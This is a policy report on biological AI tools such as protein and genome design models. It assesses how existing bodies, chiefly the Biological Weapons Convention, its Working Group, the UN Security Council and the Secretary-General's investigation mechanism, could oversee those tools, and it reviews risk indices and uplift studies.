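# Existing international institutions that could oversee biological AI tools

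## Biological AI tools and what overseeing them would require

Biological AI tools are AI models that learn from biological data, such as protein or genome sequences, and predict or design biological parts. Scientists use them to work out protein shapes, design enzymes and vaccines, estimate how a mutation changes a virus and, recently, write complete genomes. Most of that work serves medicine, farming or manufacturing. Some of the tools could also help someone make a pathogen or toxin more dangerous, and governments and security specialists have begun to ask who should oversee them.

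No international body is responsible for overseeing biological AI tools, but several do related work. The Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention ban weapons, the World Health Organization advises states on responsible research, and groups of exporting countries control the trade in sensitive goods and software. Newer government institutes test AI models, and non-governmental bodies help DNA suppliers check their orders. Any of these could in principle become a host, meaning an existing body that takes on some or all of the oversight. How well a host would do depends first on what the tools are and how they reach users.

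### What the tools are

Carter and Butchello (2026) offer a workable definition in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit in Washington. They define a biological AI tool as any AI tool that is trained on biological data and whose purpose is to predict, explain or design something in biology. Examples include Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence; RFdiffusion, which generates new protein structures to a user's specification; and Evo 2, a genome model trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA.

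A general-purpose language model such as ChatGPT or Claude learns mainly from text, and can explain a method, find a paper or write code. A biological tool usually takes in a sequence or a structure and returns another one, or a score, and the user has to know what to do with the result. The usual chatbot safeguards fit such a tool badly, because they rely on training the model to refuse harmful requests, and a request to a protein model seldom shows what the user wants the protein for. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a presentation from the research organisation RAND Europe, similarly complains that AI governance frameworks are built around content filters and refusals. She adds that the line between language models and biological tools is blurring.

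AI agents help blur the line between language models and biological tools. An agent is a language model that plans a task and runs other software to complete it. It can call a biological tool, read the output and try again, so the user needs less expertise than they would with the tool alone. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes one such system, CRISPR-GPT, which junior researchers used to carry out successful gene-editing experiments. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, focuses on agents paired with biological tools and leaves out many tools that only classify or interpret data. An oversight body would have to decide whether to cover the tool, the agent or the two together.

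### From training data to a physical molecule

In one experiment, Brian Hie of Stanford University, Samuel King and colleagues went all the way from data to a working virus. They used Evo 2 and its predecessor to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria and not people. *Science* published their results in August 2026.

The path begins with training data. The developers of Evo 2 drew on DNA from every domain of life but left out the viruses known to infect humans. A rule on training data would determine who may hold the most sensitive data or train a model on it. Such a rule would give only partial protection. Chan and colleagues report that other researchers later restored a modest part of the ability that the omission had removed.

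Training turns the data into a model, and a developer can publish or withhold its components separately. Carter and Butchello distinguish the code, which sets out the model's architecture; the training data; and the weights, the numbers set during training. The code and weights together make up the finished tool. Someone with the code, the data and enough computing power can rebuild it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Before release, an overseer could test what the model can do and set conditions on which components the developer publishes.

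A developer can let people download a model, or keep it on a server and let people use it through a programming interface. A developer who hosts the model sees how people use it, can refuse requests, and can practise managed access, which means giving a tool only to users whose identity and purpose someone has checked. The developer can do none of this with a downloaded copy.

The user gets back a sequence, in effect a text file, which can cross a border by email and which a customs inspection of physical goods will never find. The sequence is harmless until somebody builds the molecule it describes. That step is DNA synthesis, which a commercial supplier or a benchtop machine can perform. Chan and colleagues treat it as a critical control point because the sequence becomes physical there, regardless of how it was designed. Suppliers can screen both the order and the customer, but their software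 has often relied on resemblance to known hazards, and AI designs may resemble those hazards less.

According to International Business Times UK's *First AI to Design Brand New Viruses Leads Scientists to Warn*, Hie's team synthesised 302 of its most promising genomes, and 16 of them, about one in twenty, infected and killed their target bacteria. The researchers could tell which designs worked only by growing them in a laboratory. Turning a design into a working virus therefore ends with laboratory work, which biosafety rules cover, and disease surveillance applies if a virus escapes or someone releases it.

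### Why oversight is difficult

Biological tools come from a fairly large number of research groups spread over many jurisdictions, whereas a handful of technology companies produce the leading language models. *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, concludes that self-regulation is less likely to succeed among these groups. Few of them have a security department. Judging a tool's risk well requires knowing how weapons programmes work and where they get stuck, and Carter and Butchello note that many developers lack both that expertise and the money to hire it. Some would struggle to maintain even a simple user registration system, since the staff who built the tool may soon move on.

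Regulating computing power offers little control over biological AI tools. Some rules for advanced AI apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, and export controls on chips assume that dangerous models need a great many chips. Zakaria observes that developers can often build biological tools with modest computing power and open biological datasets, which hardware restrictions don't reach. GovAI is more cautious and considers it an open question how well computing power tracks a biological tool's capability or risk. Either way, a threshold that covers the largest chatbots could miss a specialised model of viral proteins.

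Academic habit also favors open release. Scientists publish code and weights so that others can check a result and build on it, and their careers depend on doing so. But full release also lets users remove any safeguards in the model, and copies remain after the developer takes the original down. Any rule that takes effect after publication comes too late for that model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), only 3 percent of 375 surveyed tools have any safeguards.

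The last difficulty is that the tools are useful, often because of the same capability that makes them worrying. A model that predicts how readily an emerging virus will spread helps people design a vaccine, but it could also guide someone trying to make a more dangerous variant. Many other tools add no significant danger. Carter and Butchello sort tools into four risk levels, would leave the lowest fully open, and expect the upper two to hold fewer tools than the lower two. An overseer's first practical task is therefore to identify the minority of models that need oversight, because putting the same burden on every tool would slow a great deal of medical research.

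### The Global Risk Index

Toby Webster and colleagues attempted this in the *Global Risk Index for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, which RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published in September 2025. They divided the field into eight categories:

- viral vector design (a vector is a virus adapted to carry genes into cells)
- protein engineering
- small biomolecule design
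- genetic modification and genome design
- prediction of pathogen properties
- prediction of interactions between host and pathogen
- immune-system modelling and vaccine design
- experimental design, simulation and automation

According to Zakaria, the team found 1,131 tools: 890 in the scientific literature, 196 through a call to experts and 45 through a targeted search. The team identified 367 that might be at the frontier of capability, and from these chose a "minimal set" of 57 that varied in task, architecture and potential for misuse.

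The assessors then scored the 57 tools on two criteria. Misuse-relevant capability is how far a tool could contribute to particular kinds of harm, judged against a different list of scenarios for each category of tool. Maturity and availability cover how developed the tool is and how easily an outsider can obtain it. The combined score placed each tool in one of three bands. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 tools were rated Red, the band of high concern for which the Index recommends action, and 15 were rated Amber, for case-by-case follow-up. The remaining 29, just over half, needed no immediate action.

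The findings on access are the more uncomfortable ones. Chan and colleagues report from the Index that 61.5 percent of the most worrying tools were fully open source, which works out at eight of the 13, and that 82.5 percent of all 57 had at least one open component. The assessors found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and its accessibility. Developers, in other words, were not holding back the riskier tools more than the others. Development was also widely scattered: the whole collection came from 76 countries and the 57 finalists from 24. (Chan and colleagues give the total as 1,107, slightly below the figure in Zakaria's presentation.)

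The team chose the 57 tools because they looked advanced, so the 23 percent marked Red is not an estimate of the share of dangerous tools in the field at large. Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the Index does not name its finalists, which avoids giving a list to people who might misuse the tools but also prevents outsiders from checking the scores. The first recommendation for the priority tools is to examine them in greater depth, with evaluations and adversarial testing. A Red mark is a reason to test a tool and does not show that anyone has caused harm with it.

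RAND is now building a continuously updated successor, the Risk Index Observatory. It plans a public website with summaries, restricted dashboards for governments, automated searches for new tools, and a calculator for developers to rate their own models. RAND says the calculator will not serve as a safety certificate. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR, 2026) lists the Observatory among the tools on show at an August event held alongside a session of the Biological Weapons Convention's working group. Diplomats have therefore seen the method, but they have not adopted it. RAND, a research organisation, cannot oblige developers to do anything.

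### How large the added risk is

Scientists disagree about how much danger the tools add today, and the most careful experiment in the area tested language models. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The participants worked alone on tasks that together model producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a gene therapy virus as a stand-in. All could use the internet, and half could also use the leading language models of summer 2025, without the usual safety classifiers.

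Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core sequence (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). Chance could easily explain that difference, but with only nine successes in all, the trial was unlikely to detect a moderate effect. The researchers later pooled the results across tasks, which suggested that a language model makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62. The models tested are now more than a year old. The benefit appears much larger for work done on a computer. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, across eight sets of biosecurity-related tasks that needed no laboratory.

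None of these studies includes a comparable trial of the biological tools themselves, so the evidence comes from what specialists have managed to design. In *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, Kaelber (2026) points to a less visible change, the rise in the share of designs that work. He estimates that about one in a thousand proteins designed to bind to a chosen target worked in 2022, and about half did in 2025. At the old rate, one person could work for a year and get nowhere, whereas a small team can now make real progress cheaply, which matters to honest and dishonest laboratories alike.

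The bacteriophage experiment extended AI design from single proteins to a whole genome. A mixture of the designed viruses also overcame bacteria that had evolved resistance to a natural one, which is the medical case for the work. In a commentary in the same issue of *Science*, extracted in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security write that the ability to compose viral genomes with generative AI now exists, and "the governance to safely steer it does not". That is a strong conclusion to draw from a small virus that kills bacteria. Chan and colleagues point to later work suggesting that Evo 2 produces viable genomes only close to known sequences, and they add that no published study has shown AI designing a new human pathogen that worked in the laboratory.

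Some scientists think this will remain true for a long time. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, a 2025 report by the US National Academies, judged that biological models of the time had limited ability to predict how a pathogen causes disease. Claus Wilke, who has designed viruses computationally, goes further in an essay quoted in Belshaw's *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon*. Wilke accepts that somebody may one day do harm with an AI-designed agent, but he is confident that an attack killing millions is not a worry for at least a few decades. In his view, deadlier viruses generally spread less easily, and nobody has done the basic science that might show a way around this tradeoff, so models have no data from such experiments to learn from.

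Kaelber, who works on AI-assisted bioengineering and on how viruses jump between species, thinks that such dismissals encourage complacency. He agrees with Wilke that present tools cannot invent a virus from nothing, and that an attacker would still need materials and services from the ordinary biology supply chain. But he disagrees about known viruses, where he argues that AI already outperforms experts at certain design tasks and lets moderately skilled people do work they previously couldn't. Wilke's argument doesn't address much of this because it is about attacks on the scale of a great pandemic.

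NTI is among those alarmed by these tools. It ran an exercise around a fictional AI-assisted pandemic, and the technical and counter-terrorism experts who took part found the scenario plausible in the near term and existing security regimes unequipped for it. Their judgment is weaker evidence than a laboratory result because it doesn't demonstrate the capability. Taken together, the evidence supports a limited claim, that design is quickly getting easier, physical work remains the main obstacle, and no one has measured how much a biological tool helps a person who means harm. This is enough to justify watching the tools closely and testing the most dangerous ones, but not closing the field.

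### Six functions and four questions

Overseeing the tools means doing six different jobs, and a body that is good at one may be useless at another.

| Function | Example |
|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | A panel of biologists studies a new genome model and reports whether it adds anything that a weapons maker lacks. |
| Rule-setting | States agree that developers must assess a tool for misuse before they publish its weights. |
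| Model testing | A secure laboratory runs a protein-design model through a standard set of tasks and scores its dangerous capabilities. |
| Access control | A hosting platform confirms a user's identity and project before it opens a high-risk tool. |
| Compliance checking | Inspectors compare a state's report on its developers with what those developers have actually released. |
| Investigation of suspected misuse | After an unusual outbreak, a team collects samples and records to find out whether someone engineered the agent. |

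The Global Risk Index is an example of the first job being done without a government mandate. It recommends, in effect, that someone else do the remaining jobs.

Four questions show how many of these jobs a given host could do. The first is whether its mandate covers the tool. A treaty may ban a weapon made with a model's help without covering the model itself, which is software with mostly peaceful uses. The second is whether the body binds the state where the developer works. International bodies seldom have direct authority over a university or company, so they depend on national implementation, the laws and enforcement by which a state applies a treaty to the people and companies under its jurisdiction. Frontier tools come from 24 countries, and oversight would have a wide gap if even a few of them did not join the treaty or did not implement it.

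The third question is whether the body has the expertise and the money. Chan and colleagues list inadequate funding and weak enforcement among the problems of international committees that have tried to write guidelines against the misuse of biotechnology. Testing a genome model requires people who understand both machine learning and pathogens, and AI companies and drug firms want to hire them too.

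The fourth is whether the body can act as quickly as developers release models. According to the Index, developers released almost as many tools in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years. Most of the 57 finalists had appeared in the 18 months before the assessment, and a committee that meets annually would have met only once or twice in that time.

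## What the Biological Weapons Convention forbids and how a suspected breach is pursued

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, is the main treaty against biological weapons, so it is the obvious first candidate for overseeing biological AI tools. It now has 190 member states, after Comoros and Kiribati joined in 2025, according to *Biological weapons and health security threats*, a summary from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

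The Convention filled a gap in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of poison gas and "bacteriological methods of warfare" but leaves states free to develop and stockpile both. Some states joined the Protocol on the condition that they could retaliate in kind. The Convention bans biological weapons themselves, in peace and in war. The Protocol still matters because the United Nations' procedure for investigating attacks grew out of it.

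Neither text mentions software, so whether the Convention covers an AI model depends on how one interprets a few articles written to cover germs, toxins and bombs.

### Article I and the ban by purpose

Article I forbids member states to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes such as medicine or protection. The same ban covers weapons, as well as equipment and delivery systems whose designers meant them to use a germ or toxin in war or for another hostile purpose.

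The article bans items by their intended purpose and doesn't list forbidden germs. Lawyers call this the general-purpose criterion. A vaccine maker may keep a dangerous virus for research, but a government that grows the same virus for a weapon breaks the treaty. Because the ban depends on purpose, it doesn't go out of date when somebody discovers or builds a new organism.

States review the Convention roughly every five years, and their declarations record how they understand it. The BWC Review Conference's *Final Document* of 1996 confirmed that Article I covers the components of agents as well as whole agents, and that it applies to "any applications resulting from genome studies". The BWC Review Conference's *Final Document of the Seventh Review Conference* (2011) extends this to developments in any other field of science relevant to the Convention. AI is now clearly one of those fields.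 But Article I can apply to a field without banning its products, as it does with the fermenters and gene sequencers that universities commonly own.

A biological AI model is not an organism or a toxin. A piece of DNA made for a banned agent would count as a component, but it is harder to argue that the model's output, a file that can't infect anyone, is one too. The convention's wording on equipment fits no better, because it covers equipment designed to *use* an agent, such as a sprayer or a warhead, and design software is used much earlier.

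The word "develop" is more useful because a government that tells its scientists to design an agent for a weapon is developing one, whether they work with pipettes or a protein model. The Convention does not define development, and a state caught at the computer stage could claim that it had no agent yet. Evidence of the work's purpose would count heavily against it. The model would then be part of the proof of a forbidden activity, even if the model itself were not forbidden.

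### Does the ban cover the model itself?

Bijl, Cürük and Ding argue in *The INTENT Framework* that the Convention already covers AI-enabled weapons, so its definition of a biological weapon needs no change. NTI published the paper in November 2025, but the views are the authors' own. They reason that whether something is a biological weapon depends on the purpose for which people use a technology. In their view, AI-designed pathogens, automated laboratories and language models that make weapons work easier all lead to a biological agent in the end, and an agent meant for hostile use falls under Article I.

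This argument works for the pathogen but applies much less to the AI model, because it depends on a biological agent being present. A capable model may exist for years before anyone uses it to make something harmful, and an overseer would want to test it or limit access during that time.

On the narrower reading, a dual-use model is neither an agent nor a weapon, so building or publishing one does not breach the convention until somebody acts with a hostile purpose. Another NTI paper from the same month, *Redefining Biological Weapons* (Borkar, Kumar and Connors, 2025), lends this reading some support. It proposes adding "digital systems, computer code" to the definition of a biological weapon and calls the change a clarification, but the change would hardly be needed if the present text clearly covered code.

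Their main concerns are a hacker who alters an order inside a DNA synthesis company so that its machine makes a toxin gene instead of a harmless one, and microbes engineered to corrode pipelines or concrete, rather than design models. UNIDIR's Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, likewise puts AI-enabled risks beside threats to agriculture and materiel, and wants the treaty strengthened to cover the full range.

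Even the wording that Borkar and colleagues suggest would not cover most biological AI tools. It covers code designed to enable the production or use of banned agents, or to disrupt critical biological supplies, for hostile purposes, and enzyme models are not designed for that. To cover them, states would have to ban a capability regardless of its purpose, and that ban would also apply to vaccine research. The gap comes from the general-purpose criterion itself, so mentioning computers in the 1972 text would not have closed it.

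If models were treated as banned items, Article II would also require states to destroy them or divert them to peaceful purposes, but no government could find and destroy every copy of an open-weight model.

Borkar and colleagues propose that states affirm the wider definition at a review conference or special meeting, which would avoid a formal amendment. That would still need general agreement, and states have failed to agree on easier cases than software. In 1996 Cuba accused the United States of spreading *Thrips palmi*, an insect that damages crops, from an aircraft. Bijl and colleagues report that at the meetings that followed, Denmark and the Netherlands said the Convention did not cover insects.

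The narrower reading is the more reliable guide to what governments would accept today. The Convention bans a weapon made with an AI tool, and a programme to make one, but not a general scientific tool that someone could misuse.

### Transfers, national laws and peaceful exchange

Article III forbids states from transferring banned items to anyone, or helping others "in any way" to make or acquire them. A government that knowingly trained a model for another country's weapons programme would therefore be in breach, even if the model itself were not a weapon. The 2011 conference declared that the article covers "international, national or sub-national" recipients, including terrorist groups.

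The same conference called for export controls that allow a transfer only when the intended use is lawful. *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, a SIPRI paper by Smith, Brockmann and Bromley (2026), describes a growing volume of transfers covered by such controls, particularly of software and technology. A licensing officer can check a named customer and a stated use, which a public download does not provide.

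Article IV, the most important article for private developers, requires each state to take any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent what Article I bans, both on its territory and anywhere else under its control. The 2011 declaration lists criminal laws among these measures and calls on states to apply them to companies as well as individuals, and to their nationals abroad where the constitution allows. It also encourages training for people with the "knowledge or capacity to modify" dangerous agents, a description that fits many users of genome models.

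A government could use Article IV to make developers assess a risky model before release or to require managed access, but no text obliges it to. States decide for themselves what is "necessary", and some have done very little. An older article from the Arms Control Association reported that a third of the countries counted had no laws against possessing or transferring biological weapons. That figure dates from the years after 2001 and may well have improved. Any country that still has no law against possessing these weapons is unlikely to have one on software that might help design them.

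Article X gives states a right to take part in the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific information for peaceful purposes, and a duty to make that exchange easier. A protein model is scientific information by any ordinary meaning, so Article X applies to biological AI tools more directly than any other article, and it supports sharing them. The 2011 conference repeated that states should not use Article III to restrict peaceful transfers. It also urged countries with advanced biotechnology to share it on "an equal and non-discriminatory basis", while keeping to the treaty's peaceful aims.

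Managed access can be compatible with Article X, depending on its design. A platform that checks every user's identity and project in the same way is fairly easy to defend. If a platform turned away whole nationalities, poorer states would have a reason to say that richer ones were using security concerns to protect their lead.

### A company that releases a model in good faith

Suppose a company trains a protein-design model for drug discovery, tests it as well as it can and publishes the weights. Two years later, a group in another country uses the model while making a weapon.

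The company has not broken the Convention, which binds states. Its government has not broken Article I, because nobody in the country had a hostile purpose. Article III also fits the case poorly, because the government transferred nothing and the company didn't know whom it was helping. The government might have to explain under Article IV whether it did enough to prevent misuse. It could reply that it had a law against biological weapons and that states had never agreed on a rule for AI models. Domestic law would determine whether the company faced a prosecution or a lawsuit, often based on what the company knew or intended.

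If the company had kept the model on its own server, it might have seen requests that pointed to a weapon. If it saw them and kept serving the user, it would be in a far worse legal position. An open-weight publisher doesn't gain this knowledge because it never sees the requests. Rules that depend on purpose can therefore expose a developer that monitors its users to more legal risk than one that cannot, which is the wrong incentive if the aim is to catch misuse early.

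Bijl and colleagues propose a framework meant to address carelessness without having to prove intent. It scores a biological research or production facility on technical risk, executive oversight, negligence and transparency, each on a four-step scale. The scores can be averaged into a tier, from Tier 1 for strong safeguards and openness to Tier 4 for strong circumstantial evidence of deliberate misuse or dangerous negligence, which could justify a formal investigation. A missing risk assessment or a lack of staff vetting would count against a facility even if nobody could show a hostile plan.

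The scheme was designed for laboratories, but much of it would suit a model developer. One could ask whether the developer assessed misuse before release, who had the power to stop publication and whether outsiders could examine the tests. The averaging needs revision, though, because a facility with the worst possible score for technical risk and the best for everything else would average 1.75, which is better than Tier 2. The paper also concedes that the scheme needs trained auditors, data systems and evaluation protocols, and that the Convention has none of them.

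### Consultation under Article V

Suppose an unusual disease breaks out and the affected government suspects another state of using an AI tool to design the agent. The Convention's normal first step is Article V, under which states promise to consult one another and cooperate in solving problems. The government can raise its questions privately, with several states or through the United Nations. It can also request a consultative meeting open to all members. The First Review Conference created that procedure, and according to a United Nations background paper, the second set out the meeting's role, format and functions more fully.

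The accused state should give what the 2011 declaration calls a "specific, timely response", but it does not have to admit inspectors. The Convention has no verification system, such as compulsory declarations and inspections, to check whether states keep their obligations. Talks on creating one collapsed in 2001 and have since resumed in another form.

A state suspected of a breach can give a false explanation, as the Soviet Union did. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a secret weapons facility in Sverdlovsk and killed seventy people, according to *Mitigating Risks from Gene Editing and Synthetic Biology*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Patrick and Barton, 2024). Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit the military connection until 1992. Formal consultative meetings on Cuba's complaint about insects in 1997 and on Russian allegations about American-backed laboratories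 in Ukraine in 2022 also ended without an agreed finding.

Consultation could still produce useful information about an AI tool. The suspicious government could ask which models a laboratory used, who trained them and on what data. If the developer was in a third country, the government could ask that country to obtain the developer's logs, which record who used a hosted model and what they requested. The third country might have nothing to hide and want to help, but it would need either a domestic legal power to demand the logs or a company willing to hand them over. The accused state would show investigators only what it chose to.

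Software makes checking harder still. Chan and colleagues observe that digital and biological artefacts are far more difficult to account for than the uranium and plutonium that nuclear inspectors track, and they see designing verification, more than the ban, as the central unsolved problem. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, but a laboratory can hide a model by copying it onto a drive and deleting the original before they visit.

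### The Security Council under Article VI

A state that believes another has broken the Convention can complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI, and should include all the evidence it has. Every member of the Convention has promised to cooperate with any investigation the Council starts.

On paper, a complaint to the UN Security Council is by far the most powerful step. The complaint may concern any breach, so the Council could investigate a secret programme before anyone released an agent. Its decisions can also bind all UN members, so in principle it could order governments to preserve and hand over a developer's access logs, training records and copies of a model.

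The UN Security Council can act on a suspected breach only with nine votes out of fifteen and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. Some of the most serious accusations involve those countries. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the US government accused Russia and North Korea of violating the Convention in a 2025 report, and that Russia has accused the United States of the same. Russia and the United States could each veto an investigation of themselves. The United States and China, which are home to many leading AI developers, could also block an order for access to their companies' records.

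In 2011 the Convention's members noted that nobody had ever used Article VI. According to doc.surf's encyclopedia entry *Biological Weapons Convention*, it has now been used once, by Russia in 2022, over the laboratories in Ukraine. Russia asked the Council to set up a commission of inquiry. Only Russia and China voted in favour, while the United States, the United Kingdom and France voted against and the other ten members abstained. The proposal needed nine votes, so it would have failed even if no member had a veto. Bijl and colleagues recount that other governments rejected the allegations and accused Russia of using the Convention to spread disinformation.

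The vote doesn't show much about how the Council would treat a well-supported complaint, but evidence from an AI tool would be easy to dispute. The accused government could say that somebody had forged the log file. Council members would need trusted specialists to check where the file came from and whether it was complete, and the Convention has no such team.

### The Secretary-General's Mechanism

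When someone may have used a biological weapon, the UN Secretary-General can send experts to investigate without going through the Security Council, under an arrangement usually known as the Secretary-General's Mechanism. The Peace Research Institute Frankfurt, in a report on biological threats (PRIF (2026)), calls it the only international mechanism currently available for the task. The General Assembly established it in 1987, and the Security Council endorsed it the following year in Resolution 620.

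Any UN member can ask for an investigation if it presents sufficiently convincing evidence that an attack may have taken place. The Secretary-General alone decides whether to start one, and no member of the Security Council can veto that decision. The Council may also ask for an investigation, and the Convention's members have invited it to do so when it receives an Article VI complaint alleging that biological weapons were used.

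The Mechanism's founding resolution covers only possible *use* that may violate the Geneva Protocol or related customary law. This seriously limits how the Mechanism could oversee AI tools. If intelligence agencies found that a state had designed a dangerous agent on a computer but had not released it, the Mechanism could not investigate. The case would have to go through Article V or Article VI of the Convention.

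The Mechanism has no standing team of investigators. Governments nominate people and laboratories to a roster, which the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) draws on when needed, according to its *Secretary-General’s Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use of Chemical and Biological Weapons*. Qualified experts can join a mission, expert consultants give advice and analytical laboratories test the samples. UNODA's July newsletter, *The Secretary-General’s Mechanism Issue 12* (2026), reports 649 qualified experts and 102 laboratories. The roster had 660 experts in December 2025, according to *The Secretary-General’s Mechanism Issue 11* (2026).

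The roster is large, but every investigation so far has concerned chemical weapons. The best known was in Syria in 2013. The Syrian government asked for it in March, and after long arguments about access the team reached Damascus in August. The team confirmed that someone had used the nerve agent sarin on a large scale, but its mandate did not let it say who. That December the Secretary-General called for a review of the lessons, which UNODA's *The Secretary-General's Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use* describes as a way to prepare for future missions. A five-month wait would be worse in a biological case, because patients recover or die, the agent changes as it spreads, and companies delete old records.

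The guidelines date from 1989, and the General Assembly endorsed them in 1990. UNODA convened experts in 2007 to update the technical appendices, mainly on biology, years before the first modern protein-design models. On 20 October 2026, Russia, China and 16 other states asked the Secretary-General to organise a review of the rules, according to *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. *中俄等18国发表联合声明* (闫, 2026), from the Chinese news site Huanqiu, reports that the statement cited advances in science and new threats such as biological terrorism. It also reports that China has nominated experts and laboratories and led laboratory exercises in 2022 and 2024.

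A review of the Mechanism could add procedures for collecting digital evidence, which investigators will need if AI design becomes common. It could also reopen the question of who may start an investigation. The Secretary-General's freedom to act without the Security Council is the Mechanism's main strength, and governments that want better technical rules would be wise to avoid renegotiating it.

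### Finding out what the AI tool did

A field mission would interview patients and doctors, read medical records and collect samples. Laboratories could then sequence the agent and compare it with known strains. If it looked very different from anything in nature, or combined features that rarely occur together, the experts might conclude that somebody had engineered it. They would find it much harder to tell whether a person or an AI model had chosen the changes, because a sequence contains no reliable record of the software used to design it.

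A saved model output that matched the agent's genome would be much better evidence. Where investigators could look for one depends on how the attacker got access to the tool. The developer of a hosted model may hold the user's account details, requests and results, but neither the Convention nor the Mechanism gives a UN team a right to see them. The team would have to ask the company, or ask the government of the country where the company operates to use its own legal powers. That country might be neither the victim nor the suspect. A small academic developer might have few records.

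If the attacker had downloaded an open-weight model, the evidence would be on the attacker's computers or in the order records of a company that made the DNA. National police can get a warrant to seize a computer, which a UN mission can't do, so they would probably find out more about the AI tool than any international team if the suspects were private individuals. If the suspect were a government, though, the police would be investigating the government they work for.

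Governments could add some of the missing expertise without changing a treaty or waiting for the review, because UNODA accepts nominations to the roster at any time. They could nominate specialists in machine learning and digital forensics, who could advise a mission on which records to request and whether a file was genuine, though the mission would still depend on the government that controlled the records to provide them.

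## The Biological Weapons Convention's institutions and the talks to strengthen them

The Biological Weapons Convention has no permanent international organisation like those that employ nuclear and chemical inspectors. Its members rely on a four-person office, scheduled meetings and declarations that many members never send. Since 2022 they have been negotiating over whether to create stronger institutions.

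### A small office and a calendar of meetings

The Convention's office is the Implementation Support Unit in Geneva, part of UNODA. Member states set it up in 2006 with three full-time staff. They later added a fourth post for 2023 to 2027 only, according to the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025). The Unit prepares meetings, collects declarations and keeps a database of offers and requests for scientific help. It also runs a sponsorship programme that brings experts from developing countries to Geneva. Thirty-three of them attended the August 2026 talks, according to *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) from CBW Events, which publishes Richard Guthrie's daily reports on the Convention's meetings. The Unit's job is to help states rather than examine them, and it has no laboratory or inspectors.

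The Convention is also short of money. Its annual budget was $1.4 million according to the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), and adding one salary since then has not changed it much. Late payment seems to be a common problem, since the Working Group's draft includes payment plans for states that have not met their dues for three years or more, and a 5 percent reserve partly meant to prevent cash shortages.

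Members meet every December for three days. About every five years they also hold a Review Conference, which makes the larger decisions. The ninth was in 2022, the tenth is due in 2027 on dates not yet fixed, and the eleventh should follow in 2032. All these meetings decide by consensus, meaning that a decision passes only if no participating state objects. Any one of the 190 members can therefore block a proposal, including one on AI.

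### Declarations that half the members send

The Convention's only regular source of information about states' activities is a set of annual declarations called confidence-building measures. States agreed on them in 1986 and have revised them since. The forms cover high-containment laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks, relevant laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine factories. No form covers AI models, so a government that funded a large genome model would not have to declare it, although it might have to list the laboratory that tested the model's designs.

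For most of the scheme's history, fewer than half the members sent a declaration in any given year. The share rose to a little over half in the early 2020s. Some governments lack the staff to gather the information, and a state that sends nothing faces no penalty. The Unit collects the forms but doesn't check whether they are accurate.

The October 2025 draft would let struggling governments send partial declarations as a first step, and give them training and a network of volunteer experts. It would also start a review of the forms at the 2027 conference and repeat it in every five-year cycle. States could use that review to add a form on AI, for example by asking each government to name the institutes that train models on data about dangerous human viruses. This would produce the first official list of such developers, but the list would have large gaps if governments kept returning forms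 at the current rate.

### Why the verification protocol failed

The Convention once came close to having inspectors. In 1994 its members created the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate stronger measures, and the group spent the following years working on a legally binding protocol. By 2001 its chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had written a compromise text. Under it, states would have declared their most relevant facilities, accepted visits to some of them and allowed investigations of suspected breaches. A new organisation would have run the system.

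The United States rejected the text in July 2001 and said that more drafting could not save it. American officials argued that the measures would not catch a determined cheat, because the same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon. They also feared that visits would expose biodefence secrets and companies' confidential information. The talks required consensus, so the American rejection ended them.

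In a CBW Events report from the 2022 Review Conference, Guthrie recalled that the critics besides Washington included a number of non-aligned states, which had objected to how the chairman put his text together. He doubted that anyone could simply reopen the old drafts, since some of their compromises no longer make sense, but he thought many of the working papers were still useful.

Both American objections apply more strongly to software. It is easier to hide than a fermenter, and a model's weights may be its developer's most valuable property. An inspector who copied the weights would have the tool itself. Any future scheme for inspecting AI developers would have to let outsiders test a model without letting them copy it, a problem the negotiators of the 1990s did not have to consider.

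### The Working Group

The subject made no progress until December 2022, when the Ninth Review Conference set up a Working Group open to all members. Its mandate covers seven topics, including verification, science and technology, national implementation and the Convention's finances. The group must also recommend how to establish two new mechanisms, one to review scientific developments and one to help states use biology for peaceful purposes. Many developing countries care most about the second, and negotiators have treated the two as a pair, even reordering paragraphs so that the provisions for each match.

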